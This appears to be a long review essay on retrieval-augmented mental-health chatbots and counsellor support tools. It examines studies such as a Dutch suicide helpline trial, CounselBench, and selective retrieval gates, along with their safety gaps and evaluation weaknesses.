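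Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ESCRAG-R1*, also tested example replies with GPT-4o, but in emotional-support conversations. With three retrieved examples, its average score from an LLM judge rose from 8.23 to 8.59. The gains were almost the reverse of those in narrative therapy. Emotional impact on the client rose most (0.60 points), and strategic coherence (following a sensible plan) rose least (0.08). Three smaller models also gained in emotional impact, but their coherence fell by 0.27 to 0.79 points.

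The difference may come from the examples in the stores. Feng and colleagues' examples contain searching questions, while the two printed by Liu and colleagues offer the client validation and comfort. A model seems to copy the manner of its examples. However, GPT-5-chat both chose the replies for the store and judged the results, so part of the gain may only show that GPT-4o's replies had become more like the ones GPT-5-chat rates highly.

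One of their conversations shows that imitation can have a drawback. A client whose friends make hurtful jokes asks whether to keep seeing them. In the first reply, the simulated therapist offers to explore what boundaries the client might set and how to approach the friends. The search then finds two examples of counsellors comforting people whose friends had hurt them. One counsellor tells the client that they don't have to go through it alone, and the other avoids direct advice.

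The final reply includes "you're not alone in this" and no longer mentions boundaries. Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because the reply is warmer and avoids premature advice. But the client had asked a direct question, and the final reply is further from answering it. The two replies came from differently trained versions of the model, so the examples may not be the only cause of the difference.

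In Wang and colleagues' CBT study, retrieval made almost no difference. For each conversation, a program found the four most similar dialogues in CICERO v2, a collection of two-person dialogues with commonsense explanations of events. The model used these to write sentences about likely causes and effects, then used those sentences to write its reply. Wang and colleagues scored the replies with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

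| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| Four similar dialogues, turned into commonsense sentences | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Choosing a CBT strategy first, no retrieval | 7.3 | 13.2 |

This is only weak evidence against retrieving counselling transcripts, because the dialogues weren't from counselling and gave the model no counsellor's reply to imitate. The strategies may also look more successful than they were, because Gemini 2.0 Flash used the same eight to write the reference replies. Any model that followed them was likely to match the wording of those replies more closely, and a good reply in different words would score badly. Still, finding similar conversations clearly isn't enough if they contain nothing worth imitating. Retrieving factual material may not be enough either. In *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot that retrieved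 explanations of CBT had no consistent advantage over one given a plain prompt when both were tested on simulated clients.

### No test of copying or safety

Feng and colleagues didn't measure how much of the five examples ended up in the replies, so we don't know whether details such as the grandmother in one of their printed questions appeared in replies to clients who had never mentioned a grandmother.

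The researchers didn't measure safety either. A senior therapist on the team was there to help prevent harm, but the participants were mostly students discussing personal challenges, and the researchers report no tests with clients in crisis. The system has to assign every message to one of four stages, none of which is meant for a client in danger. If someone wrote about suicide, the search would probably return five example replies about building trust or naming the problem. GPT-4o might still ask about immediate danger, but the examples wouldn't prompt it to.

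Zhang and colleagues did test a system with this kind of gap. It divides a first CBT session into 11 stages and chooses among seven therapeutic intentions, such as offering support or clarifying, none of which is for emergencies. In situations involving self-harm, abuse, psychosis or acute panic, it consistently chose to identify the client's unhelpful thoughts.

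## A Dutch suicide helpline trial that showed counsellors similar past chats

At the Dutch helpline 113 Suicide Prevention, Salmi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a tool that searched past chats for suggestions during a counsellor's conversation. Because the counsellors wrote every reply themselves, the researchers could try retrieval in real conversations with suicidal people, which would be much harder to justify with a chatbot.

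### What the counsellors saw

The tool was an extension to the helpline's browser-based chat program. When a counsellor asked for help, it sent the current chat to a server, which searched 3,816 anonymised, positively rated chats. The counsellor could then page through the five nearest messages by cosine similarity, each with the three messages before it.

Salmi and colleagues disabled copy-and-paste so that counsellors would put suggestions into their own words. They also trained their own embedding model on the helpline's chats, whereas an earlier version of the tool had used ready-made word embeddings based on Dutch social media and blogs.

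### No measurable gain in confidence

The researchers planned for 74 counsellors but got 48. Of the 40 who signed up in the first month, only 15 completed any questionnaires, so the researchers began recruiting at the meetings that open each shift. In the end, 27 counsellors had the tool and 21 worked as usual.

After each of up to ten shifts, counsellors rated the statement "I was able to handle difficult situations during this shift" from 1 to 10. The average over 167 questionnaires was 7.54 with the tool and 7.9 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). If we treat the questionnaires as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.0 point lower with the tool to 0.3 points higher. The true interval is probably wider, because most counsellors completed several questionnaires. The tool therefore looks unlikely to have raised counsellors'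 confidence much, but it could have raised it a little or lowered it somewhat.

The question was also a crude measure of the tool's effect, because a suggestion that helped with one awkward reply might hardly change a rating of the whole shift. Counsellors used the tool 188 times in the trial, or about seven times each. (The paper's abstract gives 188 as the number of shifts, but the body shows that it is the number of uses.)

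Confidence is a poor measure of safety, since a counsellor can feel confident and still miss a sign of danger. Salmi and colleagues didn't measure how help-seekers fared, so the trial can't show whether the tool made conversations safer.

The tool didn't seem to slow counsellors down. They took 43.8 seconds on average to reply in chats where they used it and 47.3 seconds in other chats (p = 0.32). Chats with the tool lasted 66 minutes and the rest lasted 52. Salmi and colleagues suggest that counsellors turned to it in harder conversations. That may be true, but longer chats also give counsellors more time to try the tool.

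### How often the suggestions were usable

Two of the researchers examined 180 of the uses, after excluding eight with corrupted data. They judged whether any of the five suggestions contained usable information and whether the counsellor had used it.

| | All uses | Without greetings and goodbyes | Well-timed uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 180 | 152 | 64 |
| Something usable among the five | 113 (63%) | 103 (68%) | 53 (83%) |
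| Counsellor copied a suggestion | 28 | 25 | 15 |
| Counsellor used part of one | 36 | 34 | 21 |

The percentage rises because the researchers removed badly timed uses. Some counsellors opened the tool during the greeting or the goodbye, probably to try it out. Others opened it after they had already replied, or while the help-seeker was still typing. The 83% fairly measures how well the search did when counsellors used it as intended, but 63% is closer to what they got in practice.

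Of the 53 well-timed uses that offered a usable suggestion, counsellors copied a suggestion in 15 (presumably by retyping it), used part of one in 21 and used none in 17. So only 36 of the 180 uses, or one in five, were well timed and gave the counsellor something they used.

The standard for "usable" was lenient, because one suggestion in five was enough. The judges were also on the team that built the tool. They labelled the uses separately and discussed their disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

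The researchers also looked at what the counsellor wrote next, and it would be hard to call a suggestion useless after seeing a counsellor adopt it. In the 11 well-timed uses where the researchers found nothing usable, the counsellors took nothing from the suggestions. The counsellors may have been good at spotting poor matches, or the researchers may have judged suggestions usable partly because counsellors used them. Independent counsellors who saw only the chat and the suggestions could have settled this.

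### Short, common messages and long, personal ones

The tool did best with short questions and remarks, and with situations that came up often in the stored chats. For instance, counsellors often used it when a help-seeker was reluctant to tell the people around them about being suicidal. It did worse with long messages about specific personal circumstances. A long message also tended to bring up long suggestions, which counsellors couldn't take in at a glance.

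A question like "Should I tell my parents?" probably has many close equivalents among thousands of chats, but a message about a custody hearing, a relapse into drinking and a brother who no longer calls may have none. The nearest chat might share only the custody hearing, and the counsellor's reply in it would suit a different person.

An earlier experiment at 113 suggests that a similar chat can be of little help. Salmi and colleagues had 24 interns, volunteers and trainees reply to simulated chats that had reached a difficult point. Each counsellor replied once with similar past chats, once with written advice from a senior colleague and once with no help. They rated the help from −3 (hindering) to 3 (useful). The senior colleague's advice scored 1.46, while the past chats scored −0.21, the same as no help. Eight experts who read the replies couldn't reliably tell those written with the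 past chats from those written with no help.

The counsellors also rated how far they agreed that a retrieved chat had the same problem as the current one. The average was 3.42 out of 7, compared with 2.35 for chats picked at random. The search was clearly better than chance, but its average rating was below the midpoint of the scale.

The later tool had a better embedding model and a store of well-rated chats, so it may find closer matches. However, the trial didn't compare it with a senior colleague's advice, which has an advantage even over a closely matched chat because the colleague has the present situation in mind.

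A study of crisis training also found a large gap between retrieved messages and real ones. *Towards Augmenting Crisis Counselor Training by Improving Message Retrieval* (DeMasi, Hearst and Recht, 2019) describes a program meant to simulate a young person in distress so that trainees could practise. For each message from the counsellor, the program found the most similar counsellor message in a set of role-played chats and returned the reply that had followed it. Online workers judged whether the reply made sense.

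Replies picked at random made sense 25% of the time, and the actual replies made sense 89% of the time. Searches with six kinds of embedding scored between 59% and 66%, and an older method based on shared words scored 60%. A search that picked the most probable reply did slightly better (67%), but it tended to pick short, rather generic messages.

When the workers could also see the message before the counsellor's, their approval of replies from the best embedding search fell from 66% to 61%, while approval of the real replies rose slightly. Some retrieved replies had apparently looked fine only because the workers knew so little about the conversation. Adding the earlier message to the search hardly helped, and one method, summing the two embeddings, reduced the score to 52%.

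These embeddings date from 2019 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. The replies were also held to a far lower standard than counselling requires, since a reply can make sense and still be wrong for the person. DeMasi and colleagues used role-play because they thought some real scenarios could never be fully anonymised, and they argued against any retrieval from real conversations.

### Opposite meanings, similar scores

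A search can also go wrong because of a single word. "I've told my sister how bad it is" and "I haven't told my sister how bad it is" call for quite different replies but share almost all their words. Tests in other fields suggest that many embedding models would rate the two as very similar. Salmi and colleagues don't report testing their embedding model on pairs like this.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a software check that uses cosine similarity to detect when an instruction's meaning has changed. The check missed all 56 changes, including one from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", where the similarity was 0.96. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two but paraphrase it with mostly new words, so a measure that is sensitive to wording can rate a sentence as closer to its opposite than to a paraphrase.

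Length can make this worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants. Two versions that differed only by the words "very well" had a similarity of 0.96, but with a negation in one of them the similarity was 0.98.

The choice of embedding model also matters. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the similarity of "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" ranged from 0.56 to 0.97 across models. Frias also found that some models can distinguish reversals from paraphrases. When both shared the same number of words with the original, the best two of nine set-ups ranked the paraphrase higher in 79% to 90% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are rough because each condition had only ten pairs.

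The texts that reach the top of the list matter most to a helpline. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewrote passages that supported particular claims so that they supported the opposite. For example, they changed a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal to say that it often remains elevated. When both versions were among the top 1,000 results for the topic, two recent embedding models scored the original higher 56% and 52% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. BM25 scored the original higher in 69% of pairs. This probably doesn't reflect the meaning of the claim, since BM25 only counts words, and rewriting a passage can remove words that the query contains.

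A second model that reads the query and each candidate together can correct many of these errors. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) used NevIR, a test with pairs of near-identical passages that differ in a negation or similar detail, and one question for each passage. A search that combined embeddings with word matching ranked the right passage above the other for 52% of questions. When a language model graded the top 20 results against the question, this rose to 77%, and the share of pairs with both questions right rose from 11% to 59%. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern across 20 models. Most models that read both texts together handled negation well, while most single-embedding models handled it poorly.

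A helpline would do better to add the second reading step than to train its embedding model on negation. When Petcu and colleagues trained one model this way, its accuracy on NevIR rose from 12% to 52%, but its score on an ordinary search test fell from 0.35 to 0.06. Salmi and colleagues mention two-step searches in their introduction, but their tool chose its five suggestions by cosine similarity.

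### One list of numbers for a whole message

There is also a mathematical limit on what a search with one embedding per text can return. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider a store of *n* texts in which any group of *k* texts might be the right answer to some query. They require each group to have a query for which its members all score higher than every other text, by a gap of at least 2γ in cosine similarity. The number of values in each embedding, *d*, must then satisfy

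$$d\ \geq\ \frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the logarithm of the number of possible groups. The proof rests on the fact that the queries for two different groups must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points can keep that distance from one another in *d* dimensions.

The Dutch tool's store holds 91,252 embedded messages (*n*), and *k* is 5. With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider typical, the formula gives a minimum of 22 values per embedding. Embeddings usually have hundreds or more, so this limit doesn't explain the tool's poor matches.

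But real embedding models fail long before they reach the limit. Weller and colleagues wrote 46 short descriptions of people, each listing things the person liked, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct answers. Embeddings with 12 values are enough for this in principle, but the best embedding model returned fewer than 60% of the correct descriptions in its top two. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read all 46 descriptions and answered every question correctly.

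Like long, personal messages, the descriptions each contain many separate facts. A query may depend on any one of them, but the embedding has to represent them all in a single list of numbers. This could be partly why the Dutch tool had trouble with long messages, although nobody has tested that.

BM25 got nearly all the questions right in a larger version of the test, but its score fell by 89% when Weller and colleagues replaced the items with synonyms. Relying on BM25 alone at a helpline would be risky, because people describe the same despair in very different words.

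### What a filter for good ratings leaves out

Salmi and colleagues stored only positively rated chats, hoping to collect examples of successful counselling. They don't report how many chats this filter removed or how they differed from the ones it kept. A help-seeker who breaks off in anger or panic is unlikely to complete a questionnaire, so the store probably contains few chats that ended this way.

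Some of those chats may contain excellent counselling. A counsellor may have to keep asking where someone is, or press them to involve another person, and the help-seeker may resent it. The 2021 experiment used six situations that counsellors find difficult, including one in which the help-seeker hid that they were in a dangerous place and another in which the help-seeker was extremely rude. If such chats get worse ratings, the tool will have the fewest examples for the situations where counsellors most need them.

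The rating also applies to the whole chat, so the store includes clumsy or mistaken messages from conversations that otherwise went well and leaves out very good ones from conversations that ended badly. The counsellor also can't see whether a suggested reply has failed in other chats. If a question appears in 40 well-rated chats and 60 poorly rated ones, the filtered store contains only the 40, which makes the question look as if it always works.

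Ratings could still be useful alongside other signals. Experienced counsellors could review the individual messages the tool retrieves most often, and add good replies from difficult chats, whatever their rating.

### A counsellor between the search and the client

Salmi and colleagues argue that their tool avoids the problem of harmful instructions because people wrote all the suggestions, the tool shows them in context, and a counsellor decides what to send. The first reason is weak, since people also write bad advice, but the other two do protect help-seekers. For example, a counsellor can see from the three preceding messages that a suggestion was meant for someone whose family already knew, and can discard it before the help-seeker reads it.

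A chatbot using the same search would have no such check. In 11 of the 64 well-timed uses, the researchers found nothing usable among the five suggestions. A simple RAG system would still have put all five into the prompt, and a good reply would have depended on the model ignoring them. So a search that is good enough for a counsellor may not be good enough for a chatbot.

The protection depends on the counsellor's attention. In the 2021 experiment, counsellors copied most of the senior colleague's advice with few or no changes, presumably because they trusted it. Salmi and colleagues want counsellors to trust the tool more and suggest introducing it during training. New counsellors might benefit most from examples but are also the least able to recognise a bad one.

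### Drafting a reply instead of finding one

Tools for counsellors can also write new suggestions. In *CARE*, Astrin, Segal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on chats from Sahar, an Israeli helpline that works in Hebrew and Arabic. For each language, they took 1,000 chats that the counsellors themselves had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for effectiveness, and used 800 for training. The model learned to predict each of the counsellor's messages from the conversation up to that point. It doesn't retrieve anything when it drafts a suggestion.

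A system like this could help with the long, personal messages on which the Dutch search failed, because it can write about the current chat's circumstances even if no past chat resembles them. Salmi and colleagues make the same point about language models in general. But a drafted suggestion comes from patterns learned across hundreds of chats, so the counsellor has no original chat whose three preceding messages can be compared with the current conversation.

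Astrin and colleagues compared CARE with three ordinary models and found that its suggestions were closer to what Sahar's counsellors had written. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, CARE scored 6.1 in Hebrew, compared with 0.8 to 2.1 for the others, and 20.4 in Arabic, compared with less than 1. These scores are good evidence that CARE learned the helpline's style, but not that its suggestions were better for help-seekers.

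A separate program checked whether each suggestion used the same strategy as the counsellor's real reply, and found a match for 53% of the Hebrew suggestions and 74% of the Arabic ones. It used only four categories: reflecting feelings, prompting the person to say more, suggesting a next step, and neutral. None of them covers asking about immediate danger, so CARE could match the counsellor's strategy and still omit that question even when it mattered most.

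The choice of chats could create a gap here too, because counsellors may give high ratings to chats in which they felt effective, whether or not the help-seeker agreed. A helpline could keep only the chats that both sides rated well, but that would leave even fewer difficult ones.

Astrin and colleagues evaluated CARE only with automatic measures and haven't tried it in live chats. They didn't compare it with retrieval either, though they suggest combining the two by having the model look up the helpline's own guidelines. Their example of a detached suggestion from an ordinary model is a recommendation to contact a mental health professional. CARE's suggestions sound warmer, but if someone is in immediate danger, the referral may be more useful to the counsellor.

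## Retrieving guidance for every question or only for some

Counsellors at the Dutch helpline decided when to search past chats, and often did so at the wrong moment. A chatbot needs a rule for when to search, and the simplest is to retrieve for every message, as Al Kafi and colleagues did. *When Retrieval Helps*, by Oh, Kim and Choi, compared that rule with never retrieving and with retrieving only when a reply seems to need it. Always retrieving made replies slightly more specific, but it also made the chatbot do more things that counselling experts consider unsafe. The chatbot retrieved from 40 guideline documents and no transcripts, so the results are only indirect evidence about retrieving past conversations.

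### A gate that reads the draft first

Oh and colleagues used the same model in all three conditions, which makes this a fairer test of retrieval than most. They fine-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, on MentalChat16K, which combines synthetic counselling questions and answers with anonymised transcripts. When the system retrieved, BM25 picked three chunks of up to 220 words.

In the selective condition, a set of fixed rules first checks the message for signs of suicide, self-harm, harm to others, abuse, immediate crisis or unsafe use of medication. If a rule fires, the system always retrieves, and it searches only the safety documents. Otherwise the model drafts a reply without retrieval. It then reads the message and its own draft and gives three scores from 1 to 5: how much the client needs an explanation (*u*<sub>info</sub>), how much the client needs practical coping advice (*u*<sub>cope</sub>),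 and how vague the draft is (*u*<sub>spec</sub>). The system discards the draft and writes a new reply with retrieved text if

$$\frac{u_{\text{info}}+u_{\text{cope}}+u_{\text{spec}}}{3}\geq 3.25\quad\text{or}\quad\max(u_{\text{info}},u_{\text{cope}})\geq 4$$

Suppose a student writes that he lies awake before every exam, and the model scores its draft 2 for explanation, 4 for coping and 3 for vagueness. The average of 3 is too low to trigger a search, but the 4 for coping is high enough on its own, so the system searches the coping documents. If the scores were 2, 2 and 5, the average would still be 3 and the system would send the draft without searching, even though 5 is the worst possible score for vagueness.

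The gate also depends on the model detecting its own omissions, and a model that missed a client's need while drafting may well miss it again while scoring. Oh and colleagues suggest that a separately trained gate might be more robust.

### The questions in CounselBench

Oh and colleagues took their test questions from *CounselBench*, a benchmark that Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) built with 100 mental-health professionals. The first set has 100 real questions from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists answer anonymous posts. The questions cover 20 topics, from grief to workplace conflict. The professionals rated answers from three language models and the forum's most upvoted therapist answer, without being told their sources.

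The therapists' answers did worst, averaging 2.60 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 4.29 for Meta's Llama 3.3. Raters flagged 17% of the therapists' answers for medical advice that only a clinician treating the person should give, compared with 14% of Llama's. These were informal posts, and writing one paragraph to a stranger is different from what therapists do in a session. Still, a retrieval store filled with popular forum answers may give a model worse examples than the replies it would have written alone, since upvotes, like the help-seekers' ratings at the Dutch helpline, measure whether people liked an answer.

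For the second set, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions, 20 to provoke each of six mistakes: recommending a specific medication, suggesting a specific therapy technique, speculating about symptoms, being judgmental, being apathetic, and making unfounded assumptions. The questions read like ordinary requests for help, so they don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests.

### What always retrieving changed

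An LLM judge scored the replies to both sets. Oh and colleagues report failures as rates, which the table converts to counts.

| | Original model | Tuned, never retrieves | Tuned, always retrieves | Tuned, retrieves selectively |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 ordinary questions** | | | | |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 4.39 | 4.15 | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4.92 | 4.81 | 4.78 | 4.83 |
| Specificity (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.92 | 3.97 | 3.96 |
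| Replies with medical advice | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **120 adversarial questions** | | | | |
| All failures | 0 | 3 | 11 | 3 |
| Suggesting a therapy technique (of 20) | 0 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Unfounded assumptions (of 20) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Speculating about symptoms (of 20) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Retrieval made little difference on ordinary questions. Overall quality fell by an average of 0.03 points per reply, or three points across 100 replies, while specificity rose by 0.05, or five points across 100 replies.

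The rise from 3 to 11 failures on the adversarial questions is more worrying, though the counts are small. Every condition used the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many replies got worse and how many got better, which Oh and colleagues don't report. If retrieval caused eight new failures and prevented none, a change this lopsided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If it caused 11 new failures and prevented the original three, the probability would be about 6%.

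Six of the eight extra failures were suggestions of therapy techniques, probably because the documents in the store cover grounding exercises, emotion regulation and behavioural activation, in which people with depression schedule rewarding activities. A model that receives three passages about such techniques will tend to recommend them. The professionals who worked on CounselBench count that as a failure because they think a technique needs to be fitted to the person and supervised, so a reply can fail this test because it follows the guideline faithfully.

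Some of these failures may be mild. Public leaflets recommend breathing exercises to anyone, and the count doesn't distinguish such a suggestion from advice to confront a traumatic memory alone. The intended reader also matters. Oh and colleagues modelled their store on the one in *coTherapist* (Adhikary, Rawat and Chakraborty, 2026), which contains therapy manuals, textbooks and practice guidelines. But that system supports mental-health professionals, who can judge whether a technique suits their client, while a person in distress usually can't judge whether it suits them.

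Transcripts could cause the same problem, because they contain techniques that a counsellor chose for one client, perhaps after getting to know her over several sessions. They might also lead to more unfounded assumptions than guidelines do, because they are full of details about another person's life. Nobody has run this comparison with transcripts.

### The original model did better

The original Gemma model, with neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, had no failures on the adversarial questions and the highest scores for overall quality, empathy and specificity. Fine-tuning on counselling data lowered overall quality by 0.24 points, eight times as much as always retrieving did. But it eliminated the four replies with medical advice, and Oh and colleagues give this as their reason for not judging by average quality alone. A developer choosing among these four systems could still make a good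 case for the original model, though the study doesn't show how retrieval would affect it.

The perfect score on the adversarial questions is doubtful. Li and colleagues had professionals check nine other models' replies to the same questions, and the professionals found therapy suggestions in 20% to 85% of the relevant replies, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest rate. Gemma 4 may suggest therapy less often than those models. The LLM judge may also have missed failures, because none of the eight judges that Li and colleagues tried on this task agreed well with the professionals. The best judge's F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.50 out of 1.

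The real harm from always retrieving would be larger than the table shows if the judge missed failures equally often in every condition, but smaller if it was better at spotting techniques described in the clinical language of a guideline.

### Whether the gate chose the right questions

Selective retrieval had three failures, the same number as no retrieval. The counts match almost entirely because the gate rarely triggered retrieval, so the match is weak evidence that the gate works well. The system retrieved for only nine of the 120 adversarial questions (7.5%), and its replies to the other 111 were the same as those of the version without retrieval.

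Retrieving guidance for randomly chosen questions might have worked as well as using the gate. Suppose that always retrieving makes eight particular replies worse. A system that retrieved guidance for nine of the 120 questions at random would avoid all eight about 53% of the time. To show that the gate selects questions better than chance, Oh and colleagues would have needed to compare it with retrieval for the same number of randomly chosen questions.

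Lowering the threshold from 3.25 to 2.25 led the system to retrieve for 38 of the ordinary questions and 52 of the adversarial ones, and failures rose from three to five. Three of the five were unfounded assumptions, one more than when the system retrieved for all 120 questions. Specificity was also erratic. It was 3.92 with no retrieval, 3.96 when the system retrieved for 9% of questions, 3.92 at 38% and 3.97 at 100%. The scores did not rise steadily with retrieval, so differences this small are probably noise.

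Oh and colleagues also chose the thresholds after looking at how often the gate opened on the CounselBench questions themselves, so it might open more or less often on new questions.

Experts then audited a small set of replies to questions where safety or retrieval mattered most.

| Number of times experts | Never retrieves | Always retrieves | Retrieves selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the reply | 4 | 5 | 7 |
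| Found it too vague or unhelpful | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Had a concern about safety or professional boundaries | 9 | 12 | 10 |

The experts, like the judge, found that always retrieving did worst on safety. But the gaps are one to three replies, and selective retrieval raised one more concern than no retrieval. The preferences add up to 16, so if the experts picked one reply per question, they reviewed 16 questions and had concerns about more than half of the replies written without retrieval. The audit targeted difficult questions, which would raise the rate, but the judge found only three failures in 120, which is another sign that it was lenient.

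The study therefore gives moderate evidence against adding guidelines to every prompt and very little evidence that this gate identifies when they would help. The gate usually opened because a safety rule had fired or the average of the three scores was high. A few fixed rules for dangerous messages might have produced nearly the same results.

### Exam questions and a counsellor's guidebook

Retrieval looks much better in a written exam. Peng and Nie (2025), in *Psychological Counseling Ability of Large Language Models*, tested models on 1,096 multiple-choice questions from a Chinese national exam for counsellors. ERNIE-3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, got 45.8% right. When Peng and Nie gave it a counsellor's guidebook for reference, it got 59.6%, just below the exam's pass mark of 60. (Another table in the paper gives figures that work out at 66.9%.)

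The guidebook was a review guide for the same exam, with detailed explanations, so it may have contained questions much like those in the test. The gains are consistent with this. ERNIE improved by 15.6 percentage points on questions about facts, 14.5 on questions about analysing a case and 12.3 on questions about applying knowledge to a case. If the book had supplied only missing facts, it should have helped mainly with the factual questions.

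Even if the gain is real, it may not carry over to replies. A paragraph in a book can settle which of an exam question's four options is correct, but a client's message has no fixed answer, and much of the skill lies in deciding what to leave unsaid for now. For example, one exam question asks about the steps of a breathing relaxation method. A passage on that method would help a model pick the right option, but in CounselBench the same passage might lead it to recommend the method to someone who had asked for something else, which would count as a failure.

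Peng and Nie similarly warn that knowledge of theory doesn't necessarily show an ability to practise. In *Do Large Language Models Align with Core Mental Health Counseling Competencies?*, Nguyen, Taher and colleagues tested 22 models on questions based on an American licensing exam and found this kind of gap even there. The leading models passed the minimum standard and were good at intake and assessment, but they were weaker on ethics and on the personal qualities that counselling requires.

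Newer models may also have less to gain from a textbook. In *PsychCounsel-Bench* (2025), GPT-4o scored above the standard for another American counselling exam. A textbook gives little new information to a model that already knows the material, but a retrieved passage can still make its reply less suitable.

### Vetted libraries and their gaps

Several chatbots that people have used instead restrict retrieval by controlling what the store contains. Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, reviewed 21 chatbots and found four that retrieved from collections their developers or experts had chosen. One was an experimental version of Woebot, an American self-help chatbot since withdrawn. It took its answers from the company's library of educational material and used a language model only when the library had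 no direct answer.

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, gave 81 adults this version for two weeks and gave another 79 an older, rule-based version. The researchers, all from the company that made Woebot, then read all 2,207 texts the model had generated. They found none that gave medical advice, offered a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question.

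Little of this good record can be attributed to the library, because the system also screened every message, put rules in every prompt and checked every output, and the trial didn't test these measures separately. The trial also excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to. A text could pass all the checks and still be a poor reply. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot answered that drinking can mean having a good time and making memories.

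A vetted text can still be unsuitable for a conversation with a client. VCounselor, a Chinese chatbot in the review, matches what users say to entries in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The manual is authoritative, but a model with diagnostic criteria in its prompt may be more inclined to speculate about symptoms, one of the six failures in CounselBench. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies as it wrote them, a safeguard most chatbots lack.

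A vetted library is also expensive to extend, so it tends to have gaps. *Mind the Gap* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 387 documents on Singapore's national mental-health platform with 978 questions people had posted for therapists on its forum. The largest gaps included self-critical thoughts, broken trust in relationships and fear of illness, all common reasons to seek help. If a library of 387 documents misses these topics, a store of 40 will often have nothing suitable, and a system that always retrieves three passages will still add three to the prompt.

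Chan and colleagues then filled the gaps, mostly with articles written by GPT-4o-mini. With their best search method, 162 well-chosen additions made the retrieved documents about 95% as useful as those retrieved from a library of 8,027 documents. The same method needed 898 randomly chosen additions to reach that level.

The approach could save a lot of work, but GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the articles, helped to choose which to add and scored the results. The scores covered only the documents, and the researchers didn't test any replies based on them. A clinic that filled its library this way would need people to check each new article to keep the library vetted. A helpline could still use the method for finding gaps by itself, to see which problems its stored chats rarely cover.

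### What to do when nothing matches

A system can reject poor matches by retrieving a text only if its similarity to the message exceeds a set threshold. Ana, a chatbot for people in Peru who care for relatives with dementia, works this way. If an expert-approved text is close enough to the question, the language model rephrases it. Otherwise, the chatbot can still converse freely. Ana's developers evaluated it through interviews and a satisfaction survey, described in *Designing AI-powered chatbots for dementia care in Peru*. These methods can show whether caregivers liked Ana, but not whether the threshold was well chosen.

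Under this design, the model has the least guidance when the question is most unusual. TeaBot, a chatbot that helps students in Kyrgyzstan question distorted thoughts, has a more cautious design. Olisaeloka and colleagues report that it can abstain when its confidence about the kind of distortion is low.

Karmiris (2026) found in *Deterministic Retrieval-Grounded Language Models for Clinical Counseling* that refusing to reply can fail counselling clients badly. His system retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and treatment manuals, and it writes no reply if none of them is similar enough to the client's message. In 43 of the 1,895 past or constructed cases he tested, in English and Chinese, the client would have received only "Insufficient local data to formulate response."

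One of these clients had described the sudden end of a marriage. The manuals contained guidance on grief and adjustment, but the search failed to find it. Many of the other failures involved long stories or first sessions that touched on many subjects. The search at the Dutch helpline had failed on similarly long messages. Karmiris concludes that silence was worse than a cautious, sympathetic reply would have been.

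A system can skip retrieval and still answer, as Oh and colleagues' gate does when it returns the draft. For most messages, this seems better than refusing to answer. A chatbot doesn't need a passage from a manual to acknowledge that a client's marriage has just ended and ask how she is coping. Refusing makes more sense for questions about drug doses, where an unsupported reply could do serious harm.

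Despite these failures, Karmiris reports a large benefit from retrieval. Without it, the average score for clinical fidelity (following established therapeutic practice) fell from 4.14 to 3.40 out of 5. This drop is far larger than any change in Oh and colleagues' study, perhaps partly because his judge rewarded agreement with clinical practice, while CounselBench penalises suggesting techniques. But only an LLM judge scored the replies, and it may not have distinguished clinical fidelity from the other qualities it scored. Removing the system's crisis check, which supplies no clinical knowledge, lowered clinical fidelity by 0.62 points, nearly as much as removing the guidelines.

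### Fixed replies in a crisis

When Oh and colleagues' safety rules are triggered, the model still writes the reply, with safety documents in its prompt. Other developers don't let the model write anything at that point. Karmiris's system sends a message that people wrote in advance, with emergency contacts. A Belgian chatbot in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review bypasses ChatGPT and refers the user to crisis lines. Woebot withheld worrying messages from the language model and offered the user a list of helplines.

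A fixed reply can't invent a phone number or repeat a stranger's story from a transcript. In Karmiris's test, the average safety score fell from 4.61 to 3.72 without the crisis check. He found that the model's own replies to suicidal clients were sympathetic but lacked urgency.

A fixed reply, however, takes no account of what the person has just said. One client wrote that she had been thinking about death a lot but didn't want to die and wasn't suicidal. The system told her that she might be at immediate risk and should contact the emergency services. Another client got the same message after mentioning a friend's suicide attempt while asking for relationship advice. The system raised ten such false alarms in the 783 English cases. Getting this response to an honest remark about death may discourage a client from making another.

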